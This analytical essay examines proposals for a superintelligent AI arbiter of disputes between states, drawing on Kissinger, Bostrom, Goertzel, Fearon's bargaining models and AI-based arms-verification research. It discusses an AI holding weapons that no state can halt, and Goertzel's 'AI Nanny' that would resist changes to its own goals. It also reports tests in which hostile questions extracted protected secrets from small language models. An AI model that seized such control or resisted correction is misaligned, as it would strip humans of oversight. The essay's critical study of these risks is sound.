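# A superintelligent AI as neutral arbiter of international security

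## The proposal and where it comes from

An AI arbiter would be an AI system to which states submit security disputes for a decision. The idea belongs to the literature on superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". It appeals because a machine has no homeland or voters, so two hostile governments might trust it even if they would not trust any third government. Some writers also imagine an enforcing arbiter, which would control the weapons, surveillance networks or computing facilities needed to impose its decisions. Neither kind exists, so most of the argument rests on political theory, historical analogy and thought experiments, and only a little on tests of present-day AI systems.

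A recent version comes from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft. Their book *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) has a chapter on security. In the same month, the journal Foreign Affairs published a version of that chapter as *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024). Both texts came out a year after Kissinger's death.

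At the very end of the Foreign Affairs article, Kissinger and his two co-authors suppose that people will accept machines more readily in security than in science, where machines displace them. In security, they write, people may accept "the impartiality of a mechanical third party" as superior to human self-interest, much as a couple in a bitter divorce see the need for a mediator. They add that selfishness itself may prepare people for this, presumably because anyone who expects every human judge to be self-interested has a reason to prefer a judge that isn't. They predict what people will accept, but say little about whether the machine would deserve their trust beyond asserting that AI is "immune to fear and favor". They describe no institution that would house the machine and no procedure for bringing a case before it.

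Beyond a fair hearing, Kissinger and colleagues hope AI could find "globally optimal solutions" over longer horizons than human leaders can manage, and so align competing interests. An immediate, carefully calculated transfer of territory by machines might settle a dispute that people would have fought over. In the same pages, Kissinger and colleagues warn that once people have seen how poorly humans correct their own mistakes, they may find it hard to admit that they have "come to cede too much power to machines" in matters of survival. Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis* quotes a related fear from the book, that AI whose conclusions nobody can follow might bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". One example would be a ruling on a border or a missile test whose reasoning neither government could understand.

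Reviewers criticised the security argument. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) called the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" about how AI will affect the future. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, quotes the chapter describing AI as both a key determinant of world order and an indiscriminately destabilising force, and finds the two claims contradictory. Lindsay also holds that judgment, meaning the setting of goals and values, remains a human function, and that an AI has "literally no skin in the game" while humans are prepared to kill and die.

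That last point is central to the dispute, because Lindsay and the writers he attacks draw opposite conclusions from the same property. A machine with nothing at stake cannot profit from its own ruling, which recommends it as a judge, but it also has nothing to lose if the ruling starts a war. Kissinger and colleagues recognize the second point when they discuss AI as a combatant. They note that pain has taught human armies restraint, and that a chess program that had never learned how a game ends might play on to the last pawn. They do not connect the two points, but an arbiter that enforced its rulings would be both judge and combatant.

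The three men do not propose to set up such an arbiter. According to Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, the book's practical schemes are two human institutions for governing AI: a supranational body to license AI production facilities, and a protocol between the United States and China for managing the dangers jointly. Reiss doubts both, asking how the licensing body would punish violators and whether other states would accept a permanently subordinate position under a pact between the two powers. Russia Matters reports that Schmidt, at a public discussion of the book in November 2024, warned against the centralisation of power and based his recommendations heavily on Cold War experience. The mechanical third party is best read as an undeveloped speculation about how to meet a need much older than AI.

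### Why states have no referee

A state that fears a violent neighbour has no police to call. The International Court of Justice can rule between two states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean that no authority stands above states, however orderly the world is from day to day.

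The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Suppose one state buys missiles only to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot see its intentions and has to plan for what the missiles could do, so it buys missiles too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and in more danger, although neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is worst when weapons favour the side that strikes first and look the same whatever their owner intends, and mildest when states rely on plainly defensive measures such as fortresses.

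Kissinger and colleagues argue that superintelligence would produce this dilemma in an "existential" form. The first side to obtain it might want above all to stop anyone else from doing so, and would assume that its rival was thinking the same way. It could then sabotage the rival's programme without declaring war, much as the Stuxnet computer worm was used to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges. Each side would find it hard to tell whether it was ahead, because laboratories can stop publishing or publish misleading results. There is a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project because Western journals had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. AI therefore looks like a bad case on Jervis's second condition. It is less clear how AI fares on his first, since Kissinger and colleagues think it might let cyber defence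 catch up with cyber attack.

A milder form of the dilemma is already visible in American policy. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States feel safe enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she writes that nobody had a clear answer, and that the policies themselves imply that a larger lead is always better. She adds that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, but this has not calmed anyone. If Qian is right that the fear follows perceived threats more than measurements, an arbiter that told each side the truth about the other would ease the dilemma less than one might hope.

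The idea of a third party with the power to enforce peace is old. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that individuals escape mutual fear by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to punish whoever breaks the peace. If some body could be relied on to defeat any state that attacked another, each state could disarm without having to trust its rival, and could safely sign agreements that one side might later profit from breaking. Immanuel Kant raised a lasting objection in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred a league of free states to a universal monarchy, because he expected the monarchy to become a soulless despotism and then collapse back into anarchy.

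### The Baruch Plan

Kissinger and Allison observe in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that many people now look to history for guidance on AI, and nuclear history holds a close precedent. On 14 June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to hand the dangerous parts of the technology to an international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He based it on a report that Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had prepared that March.

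Besides inspecting, the proposed International Atomic Development Authority would have held a monopoly on mining uranium and thorium, refined the ores, owned the resulting materials, and built and run the nuclear plants. According to the earlier report, peaceful and military uses of the atom share most of their steps, so inspectors who only watched national plants would always be trying to catch governments with a motive to cheat. If only the Authority could lawfully run a plant or own the material, any national plant would be an obvious violation. The United States would give up its atomic weapons in return for this system and a pledge by all other countries not to make any.

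Baruch added a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a penalty against a state that broke the agreement. His logic is hard to fault, since a great power's commitment means little if that power can veto its own punishment. Of all the clauses, this one also affected the Soviet Union most directly.

Moscow declined to endorse the plan in December 1946. It objected publicly that the United States and its Western European allies dominated the United Nations, and that no body under their influence would handle atomic weapons even-handedly. The Chinese seat on the Security Council then also belonged to an anti-communist government aligned with Washington, so without a veto the Soviet Union would have faced a standing majority of opponents. Moscow also objected that the plan let the Americans keep their bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet counter-proposal asked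 them to destroy the bombs first and discuss inspection afterwards. Stalin's own bomb project, which ran at full speed throughout the talks, lay behind both objections. Negotiations dragged on into 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Historians still disagree about whether Washington expected the Soviet Union to accept the plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who at first had high hopes for it, later concluded that Congress had insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would refuse. In 1948 he had suggested that the United States might threaten immediate war to force nuclear disarmament on the Soviet Union. The episode is uncomfortable for anyone drawn to a neutral enforcer, because it suggests that supporters may consider imposing one if a side refuses it.

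An AI arbiter would address the complaint about votes, at least on paper, because member states could not form a majority inside a machine. The Soviet question would return as a question about who had built and trained the machine. States would still quarrel over who disarms first and still face intrusive inspections, and an arbiter could do nothing about a government that would rather have the weapon.

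### Machines as guardians

Several writers had given superintelligent AI a governing role well before 2024, for reasons that had little to do with settling disputes between states. The main term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "What is a Singleton?" (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems, including arms races, that separate powers fail to solve. However, a bad singleton would have no rival to check it, perhaps for a very long time. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he returned to the Baruch Plan while arguing that a power with a large enough lead in superintelligence would use it to establish a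 benign singleton.

Bostrom made the need look more urgent in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning useful or mixed, and humanity has not yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited means of preventive policing, the world has limited means of global governance, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use any weapon. One of his cases is a weapon that rewards whichever great power strikes first, an extreme form of the security dilemma. His remedy there is effective global governance. For weapons that a small group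 could make at home, it is preventive policing, which might mean surveillance of everybody. Bostrom presents the argument as a hypothesis and discusses the dangers of these remedies at length. The urn illustrates the risk without indicating how many black balls there are.

The most concrete design comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked in a 2012 article whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny" to delay much more powerful AI until people understood it better. He was exploring the option more than campaigning for it. The Nanny would be only mildly more intelligent than humans, but it would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a large force of robots, and block technologies that threatened its mission. It would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of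 them in advance, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The majority rule is flawed when applied to disputes between states, because the rest of humanity can outvote any single country.

Émile P. Torres, writing as Phil Torres in the 2018 chapter "Superintelligence and the Future of Governance", reached a similar conclusion from a different concern. Torres argues that emerging technologies such as synthetic biology give small groups and even individuals destructive power that only states once had. Some scholars respond that states should watch their citizens more closely. Torres replies that more surveillance will not be enough, because the same technologies are weakening the state's ability to enforce any law. In Torres's view, the only plausible solution left is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. The argument works by elimination, so it depends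 on the list of alternatives being complete. Even if every step is correct, it shows that a friendly superintelligent ruler would be worth having but leaves open whether anyone can make one. Torres accepts this and concludes that the problem of controlling such a system should have priority.

In *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), the historian Michael Bess distinguishes two routes to superintelligent machines. In a hard takeoff, the change is swift and ruptures history. In a soft takeoff, it comes in increments and produces relatively stable machines that do not go through exponential cycles of self-improvement. Bess was not writing about arbiters there, but the distinction matters for them. Governments could test a stable machine on small disputes for years before trusting it with large ones. After a hard takeoff, they might have no trial period, or the machine they had tested might have changed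 by the time it gave rulings.

### Five degrees of delegation

These proposals ask states to give up very different things. A divorce mediator and Goertzel's Nanny have little in common except that both are third parties, so it helps to separate five tasks that states could hand to an AI.

| Task | What the AI does | What states keep | What a serious error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Gives a government analysis and options | Every decision | Mislead a government into a bad choice |
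| Mediating | Gathers information from both sides and proposes terms | The right to refuse | Favour one side unnoticed, or leak what the other confided |
| Deciding | Gives a ruling that the parties have agreed to treat as binding | Their weapons, and so the ability to defy the ruling | Give an unjust outcome the standing of law |
| Inspecting | Monitors sites, sensors and records for violations | The choice of response | Raise a false alarm, or miss real cheating |
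| Holding the means of force | Imposes decisions with weapons or infrastructure under its control | Possibly nothing that could stop it | Do harm that no state can halt |

The risks differ in kind as well as in size, and the tasks cannot be neatly ranked from least to most dangerous. An AI inspector may have no say in any dispute and still see more military secrets than an AI judge ever would. The biggest difference is between using force and the other tasks, because a government may be unable to withdraw from an arbiter that holds the weapons. If it loses confidence in an adviser, mediator, judge or inspector, it can stop cooperating, though this would do some harm to its reputation and perhaps to the peace.

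Arguments for one task therefore do not carry over to another, and the literature is careless about this. The divorce comparison supports only mediation, since a couple who hire a mediator do not hand over their property. The Baruch Plan combined inspection with ownership of the dangerous material but left punishment to states acting through the United Nations. The AI Nanny and supersingleton proposals include the use of force. Some tasks are also likely to turn into others, though this is conjecture. If both governments in a dispute always followed the same adviser, the adviser would in effect be deciding the outcome.

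### Late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were capable enough to worry defence ministries, but the evidence of their capability was little guide to whether they were fit to judge between states. Lindsay notes that developers at Anthropic were already using its model Claude to help write software for new versions of Claude, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence in the strict sense. Bessent's published aims for the dialogue were to exchange methods for testing models, to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and to keep "human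 judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They did not include an AI arbiter. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump also rejected any global regulation or control of AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). An AI that launched major operations on its own authority would contradict the Shenzhen understanding, but one that only mediated or inspected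 would not. An AI inspector might even provide the monitoring that the understanding lacks, if the two governments would let it in.

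## What a third party can do for rival armed states

Whether an inspector, mediator or judge could prevent a war depends on why states fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) points out that war destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. Neither high stakes nor the absence of a world government explains why they fail to do so.

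Rival states usually have room for a peaceful agreement because war harms both sides. In a simple example, states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability 0.6, and the fighting causes losses worth 0.1 to A and 0.15 to B, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width, 0.25, is the two sides' combined losses from fighting. He proves that such a range always exists if the sides accept that there is some true probability of victory, do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and can divide the stake.

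Fearon identifies three reasons rational governments can still go to war. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one side would later gain by breaking it. Or the stake may be indivisible, so that no available settlement is one both sides prefer to war, though he finds this explanation less convincing than the others.

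### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A has counted B's old tanks and believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B has a secret new missile and puts A's chances at 0.5. A insists on at least 0.7 of the territory and B on at least 0.35, which together exceed the whole. B could tell A about the missile, but it would have reason to make the same claim without one to get better terms, so A has no reason to believe it. If B proved the claim by showing the weapon, A could prepare against it. Fearon concludes that quiet diplomacy sometimes cannot reveal how strong or determined a state is, and that a government may have to run a real risk of war to convince its rival.

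An intelligent third party looks most useful when rivals disagree about how a war between them would go. Fearon separates disagreement caused by secrets from disagreement caused by the complexity of war, which can lead two general staffs to different forecasts from the same facts. He leaves the second kind out of his theory because fully rational analysts would not suffer from it. If both governments recognised an AI as the better forecaster, it could reduce this kind of disagreement without learning either side's secrets. Disagreement caused by secrets is harder to resolve, because the AI would have to obtain them and each government would have to believe what it then said about the other.

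Even very good information might not prevent every war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, an arbiter might make wars rarer without being able to promise that any given crisis would end peacefully.

### When one side is getting stronger

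Suppose instead that the states have no secrets from each other. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6 this year and 0.9 from next year on, perhaps because A is about to deploy a new weapon. From next year, A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year by fighting and will accept no less in peace, so B can expect at most 0.2 a year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.25 a year, assuming that the winner keeps the territory permanently and that the war's damage is also permanent.

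To compare these, B has to weigh later years against the present one. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain next year counts for 95 per cent of the same gain today, a gain the year after for 95 per cent of that, and so on. War now is therefore worth 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 to B. The most A can offer is the whole territory this year and 0.2 in every later year, which is worth 1 + (0.95 × 0.2) / 0.05 = 4.8. So B attacks, even though it is the weaker side and could have the whole territory this year without fighting.

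Fearon argues that a declining state like B fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. A could promise to remain content with 0.7, and its leaders might mean it, but nothing would make A keep the promise once it is stronger. The example above is close, since B would take the offer if the discount factor were below about 0.94. It also counts the costs of war every year. In Fearon's own model, the states bear those costs once and A takes as much as it can after it grows stronger. With the same figures, attacking is then worth 7.85 to B and peace about 2.8. In general, B attacks in his model whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of victory before and after the shift, c is B's cost of war and δ is the discount factor.

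Commitment also fails when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will then refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.60, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot each other in the back. He doubts that this logic often causes a war on its own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not conclude that war was inevitable regardless of what diplomats agreed. A first-strike advantage more plausibly shrinks the bargaining range and leaves less room for other mistakes.

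AI could itself make one side stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the possibility that rivals of the United States might take extreme preventive action if they expect it to gain decisive superiority from powerful AI. The paper stresses that nobody knows whether such superiority is achievable. A rival that shares this doubt should be easier to reassure, because it needs less convincing that waiting is safe.

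### What the arbiter would have to threaten

Suppose A and B ask an AI arbiter to fix the division permanently at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Both prefer this to fighting now. Next year, however, A could get 0.8 by war, so the arbiter has to threaten A with a loss of more than 0.1 a year, and both states have to believe the threat. The loss might come from sanctions or from military help for B. If that help cut A's chance of victory from 0.9 to below 0.8, war would bring A less than the 0.7 it already has.

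A well-designed bargain can reduce the penalty the arbiter has to threaten. If A gives B the whole territory in the first year, B will accept about 0.21 a year afterwards, and the arbiter then needs to threaten A with a loss of only a little over 0.01 a year. A very capable mediator might find many such arrangements that human diplomats miss. It might also persuade A to give up part of its new weapon programme. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength if that saves it from being attacked. Something must still hold A to the bargain, either a threatened loss or a limit on its weapons that it cannot quietly undo, because B will not settle for 0.2 a year and A, once stronger, will not freely settle for less than 0.8.

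This commitment problem is the main reason to doubt that superintelligence alone would bring peace. An AI could give both governments a perfect forecast and they would still go to war. The forecast itself prompts B to attack, since if B had not noticed A's new weapon, it would have accepted a fair share this year and been surprised the next. Greater intelligence may remove the causes of war that come from poor information, but solving a commitment problem requires some way to bind the parties to their agreements. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) likewise treats understanding other parties and making commitments as separate capabilities, both of which cooperation may require.

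A threat that works today may also stop working. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that looks large now could seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and more powerful. Governments also change, and a promise that shows what today's leaders intend is little evidence of what their successors will intend. In the example, the arbiter's threat has to exceed what A would gain from war after growing stronger, when A will also be better able to resist the arbiter.

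### A mediator without force

Third parties mediated 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 per cent of those from 1990 onwards, according to figures cited in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015). Most of these mediators could not enforce their proposals. To examine how much this matters, Hörner and colleagues compare a mediator with an idealised arbitrator who can enforce a decision, a power that real international arbitrators usually lack.

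In the model, each of two states is either strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which. The third party hears each side in confidence, then proposes a split or gives up, in which case the states fight. Surprisingly, the best mediator prevents exactly as many wars as the best arbitrator.

For example, suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, a strong state beats a weak one four times in five, and each state is as likely to be strong as weak. A strong state that knew its rival was weak could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from war, so it would reject anything less. An arbitrator could impose a share of about 0.60 on it anyway. A mediator can't impose a share, so it has to hide some of what it knows. Under the formulas of Hörner and colleagues, when a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator proposes 0.64 for the strong side about 69 per cent of the time and an equal split the other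 31 per cent. It also proposes equal splits to some pairs of strong states. A strong state that is offered half therefore can't tell which kind of rival it faces. At these odds it can expect exactly a half from fighting, so it does no worse by accepting. The overall risk of war is 14 per cent with either the mediator or the arbitrator, compared with 21 per cent if the two states meet once and exchange claims directly.

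The mediator must also be prepared to quit and let the two sides fight. If a claim of strength carried no risk, every weak state would make one. In the example, when both sides claim to be strong, the mediator has to quit four times in seven. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting does no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who cannot commit to quitting either does worse, because no scheme exists that both sides would agree to enter. An AI might keep this commitment more reliably than a human diplomat who can see a war coming, but its designers would first have to accept that it would sometimes let an avoidable war happen.

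This kind of mediation also conflicts with the common demand that AI systems explain themselves. If the mediator gave a strong state its full reasons for proposing an even split, the state would learn when its rival was weak, and would then reject the proposal and attack. Governments could inspect the general rule in advance, but the mediator could not explain how it applied the rule in a live dispute.

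The equivalence between mediator and arbitrator holds only under narrow conditions. It requires each side's strength to stay the same after the deal, so it doesn't help A and B once A's power begins to rise. A and B also have no secrets from each other, so a mediator who works by managing secrets can't help them. The type of secret matters too. Hörner and colleagues note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage for confidential mediation over direct talks when each side hides its own cost of fighting rather than its chance of winning.

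### Peacemaking and the incentive to arm

All of this takes the states' weapons as given. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) examines how the prospect of peacemaking affects the decision to arm. The risk of a destructive war discourages states from arming and entering disputes, so an institution that makes war less likely also makes arming safer. In the paper's model, two states each decide in secret whether to pay for weapons, and then they negotiate. Direct talks improve the chance of peace at any given level of armament. But when weapons are neither very cheap nor very expensive, the talks encourage so much arming that wars become more frequent overall. Confidential mediation reduces both arming and war.

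An earlier draft with the same title, by Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2016), contains formulas that fit the example of strong and weak states. If weapons cost 0.09 and there are no talks, each state arms half the time. War follows whenever both have armed, so the risk of war is 25 per cent. Arming and staying weak then have the same payoff, 0.43. Direct talks allow some pairs of armed states to settle, which raises the payoff from arming to about 0.44 and tempts more states to arm. In the draft's model, there is no stable outcome in which states make the best use of such talks and also hold back from arming, so they may end up arming and fighting every time. This result assumes that states always use talks in the most peaceful way available, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

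With a confidential mediator, the payoff from staying weak rises to about 0.45, because weak states get better terms from strong ones, while the payoff from arming stays at 0.43. Arming falls to about 44 per cent and the risk of war to about 17 per cent. The mediator is called in after states have already bought their weapons, and it only tries to give weak states as little reason as possible to pretend to be strong, but this also gives them less reason to arm in the first place.

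These mediators have no weapons, no money and no information beyond what the two sides tell them. An enforcing arbiter would have at least some of these, and its guarantees could create bad incentives. Meirowitz and colleagues cite evidence from the political scientist Alan Kuperman that expecting humanitarian intervention has emboldened weaker groups to provoke stronger opponents. A state guaranteed 0.3 of the territory however it behaved might become similarly reckless.

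### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

A superintelligent mediator might know more than the parties tell it, for instance from satellite images or intercepted messages. It would then need them to believe its account of the facts. Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that neutrality can make a mediator harder to believe.

In the earlier example, suppose that before the shift in power A is unsure how willing B is to fight. A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that war would reduce B's payoff by only 0.05, in which case B will fight rather than let A have more than 0.65. Otherwise B will give up as much as 0.75. A will gamble on demanding 0.75, because it can expect 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is more than a safe 0.65. A mediator who knew that B would fight could prevent the war by telling A. But a mediator who wanted only peace would give that warning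 whether or not it was true, since a frightened A asks for less, so A has no reason to listen. A could believe a mediator who wanted A to do well, because that mediator would advise restraint only when B really was ready to fight.

Kydd gives the example of the 1982 Falklands crisis, which Argentina presumably would not have started if it had known that Britain would fight rather than accept a military takeover of the islands. Believable advice on that point might have prevented the war.

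Kissinger and his co-authors recommended a mechanical third party for its impartiality. By Kydd's argument, however, a government should discount warnings from an AI built solely to minimise the chance of war. Bias does not help in every kind of mediation, though. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) finds that a mediator trying to build trust between two parties in a single encounter is ineffective if it favours either side or cares only about cooperation. The mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not find conflict too costly.

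A mediator may not have to take sides to be credible. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's first model and argue that democratic governments make more credible mediators because their press is more likely to expose a deception, which gives them more to lose by lying. An AI has no voters to punish it, but one that handled many disputes could build a record that others could check. More directly, its developers could try to make it report the truth even when the truth raised the risk of war. That would answer Kydd's objection better than neutrality does, provided that governments had some way to confirm the AI was truthful in such cases.

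### Stakes that nobody can share, and leaders who want war

Fearon thinks compromise is usually possible even in disputes that seem to rule it out, such as one over a holy site or a throne. States can compensate each other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or with concessions on other matters. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. An AI that could search thousands of possible packages might well find one that the negotiators had missed. But negotiations often fail for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. When a quarrel over the Spanish succession led to the Franco-Prussian War, the rival candidates could in theory have reigned in alternate years, but no public would have accepted it. Fearon suspects that domestic politics, particularly nationalism, does more to make territory indivisible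 than anything about the land.

Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Suppose A and B cannot split their territory and agree to a draw that gives A a 60 per cent chance of all of it. Before the draw, both prefer it to war, since A expects 0.6 from the draw and 0.5 from war, while B expects 0.4 and 0.25. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing and can still expect 0.5 from war. An AI could run a fair draw, but to enforce the result it would have to threaten a losing A with a penalty of more than 0.5, or a losing B with more than 0.25, whereas 0.1 was enough to protect a negotiated split.

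Fearon's theory also leaves out leaders who profit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer, although he considers them very important in practice. Suppose A's ruler suffers none of the harm of fighting and gains 0.2 because war would strengthen the ruler's hold on power. War is then worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 to the ruler, but B will concede no more than 0.75. More accurate forecasts would not close that gap of 0.05. An AI might help by showing A's citizens who would gain and who would suffer, but the ruler decides whether A submits to an arbiter and could refuse. The arbiter might instead offer the ruler a safe retirement worth more than 0.05. The ruler would then have to trust whoever guaranteed it, which raises the commitment problem again.

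## How an AI would establish facts and propose settlements

Suppose A and B have agreed to keep no more than 100 long-range missiles each, and A accuses B of hiding extra ones. An AI arbiter would need to get evidence from B, decide whether B had broken the limit, and then propose terms. Researchers have tried out parts of this process with present-day AI systems, mostly in commercial or civic settings.

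### Evidence that a state dare not show

A state accused of violating an arms agreement could show that it had complied by letting its rival's inspectors count every missile and search every factory, but the rival would then know where to aim. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. An innocent state might therefore refuse an inspection, and its rival could not distinguish that refusal from a guilty state's.

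Human inspectors make the problem worse, because they notice and remember things outside their assignment. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and that both sides can read all of it beforehand. The 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one party whether the other is complying while protecting the most important secrets of both. A has secrets to protect too. Its questions might reveal what its spies have already found, and if B knew every test in advance, it could cheat and still pass.

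### An inspector that reports only a verdict

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two millionaires can find out which of them is richer without revealing how much money either has. Such methods work only for questions that someone can turn into an exact calculation. Whether a factory is secretly making missiles is not such a question, because the answer depends on reading delivery notes, photographs and work rosters together.

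*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes using a capable AI model as the trusted third party for questions like this. The two sides agree beforehand on the model, the instruction it will follow, the data it may receive and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. The model reads the company's code and database but can output only "YES" or "NO". In the missile dispute, the model would read B's production records and give A only a "YES" or "NO".

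The scheme requires a model that is good enough at the task and stateless, meaning it retains nothing from one case to the next. Both sides must also be able to confirm that information flows only along the agreed paths. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a physical version in which the parties build an openly published model into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, and place it in a cage that blocks radio signals. The parties cut the power to erase the chip's memory, and the model can reply only with a number from 1 to 10. The researchers say that all the required properties are only partly achievable today. They also concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because human language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a model will always interpret a question correctly.

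In their own small test, they gave the model Gemini-1.5-Flash a thousand random networks and asked it to check whether a proposed colouring ever gave two linked points the same colour. It was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised 14 per cent of the valid colourings. An inspector with that record would fail to clear six innocent states out of seven. Gemini-1.5-Flash dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the score matters little now. The more lasting finding is that the model succeeded more often at writing a correct program to do the check. An AI inspector could likewise leave the counting to ordinary software and use its own judgment only where the evidence is messy.

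Shumailov and colleagues raise another difficulty that stronger models do not remove. To confirm which model is running, both governments would in practice need access to it. B could then test forged records on its own copy until it found a set that passed. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but A and B would then have to trust whoever had built it.

### A working prototype

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working version of this idea that uses small language models. The models run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed digital fingerprint that lets someone elsewhere confirm which program ran. In one of the three tasks, several parties submit confidential lists and learn only which categories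 the lists share. Two intelligence services might use something similar to check whether they suspect the same kinds of smuggling.

Sealed hardware does not stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers. When Duddu and He tested undefended models with hostile questions, the models disclosed protected details in 49 to 100 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked, which reduced leaks to between 0 and 4 per cent. In the question-answering task, these defences increased response time from 2 or 3 seconds to about 11, or about 40 if the second model rewrote the answer.

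A leak rate of 4 per cent is a great improvement, but it is still high for military secrets. If each hostile question independently had a 4 per cent chance of success, 25 questions would have a 64 per cent chance of extracting something. The true rate might also be higher, because Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to catch paraphrased leaks and to count those that remained. A paraphrase subtle enough to pass the filter might also have escaped the count.

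The prototype protects only details that someone has marked as sensitive in advance. A government could mark the obvious ones, but it might not know which harmless-looking fact would reveal something sensitive when combined with what its rival already knows.

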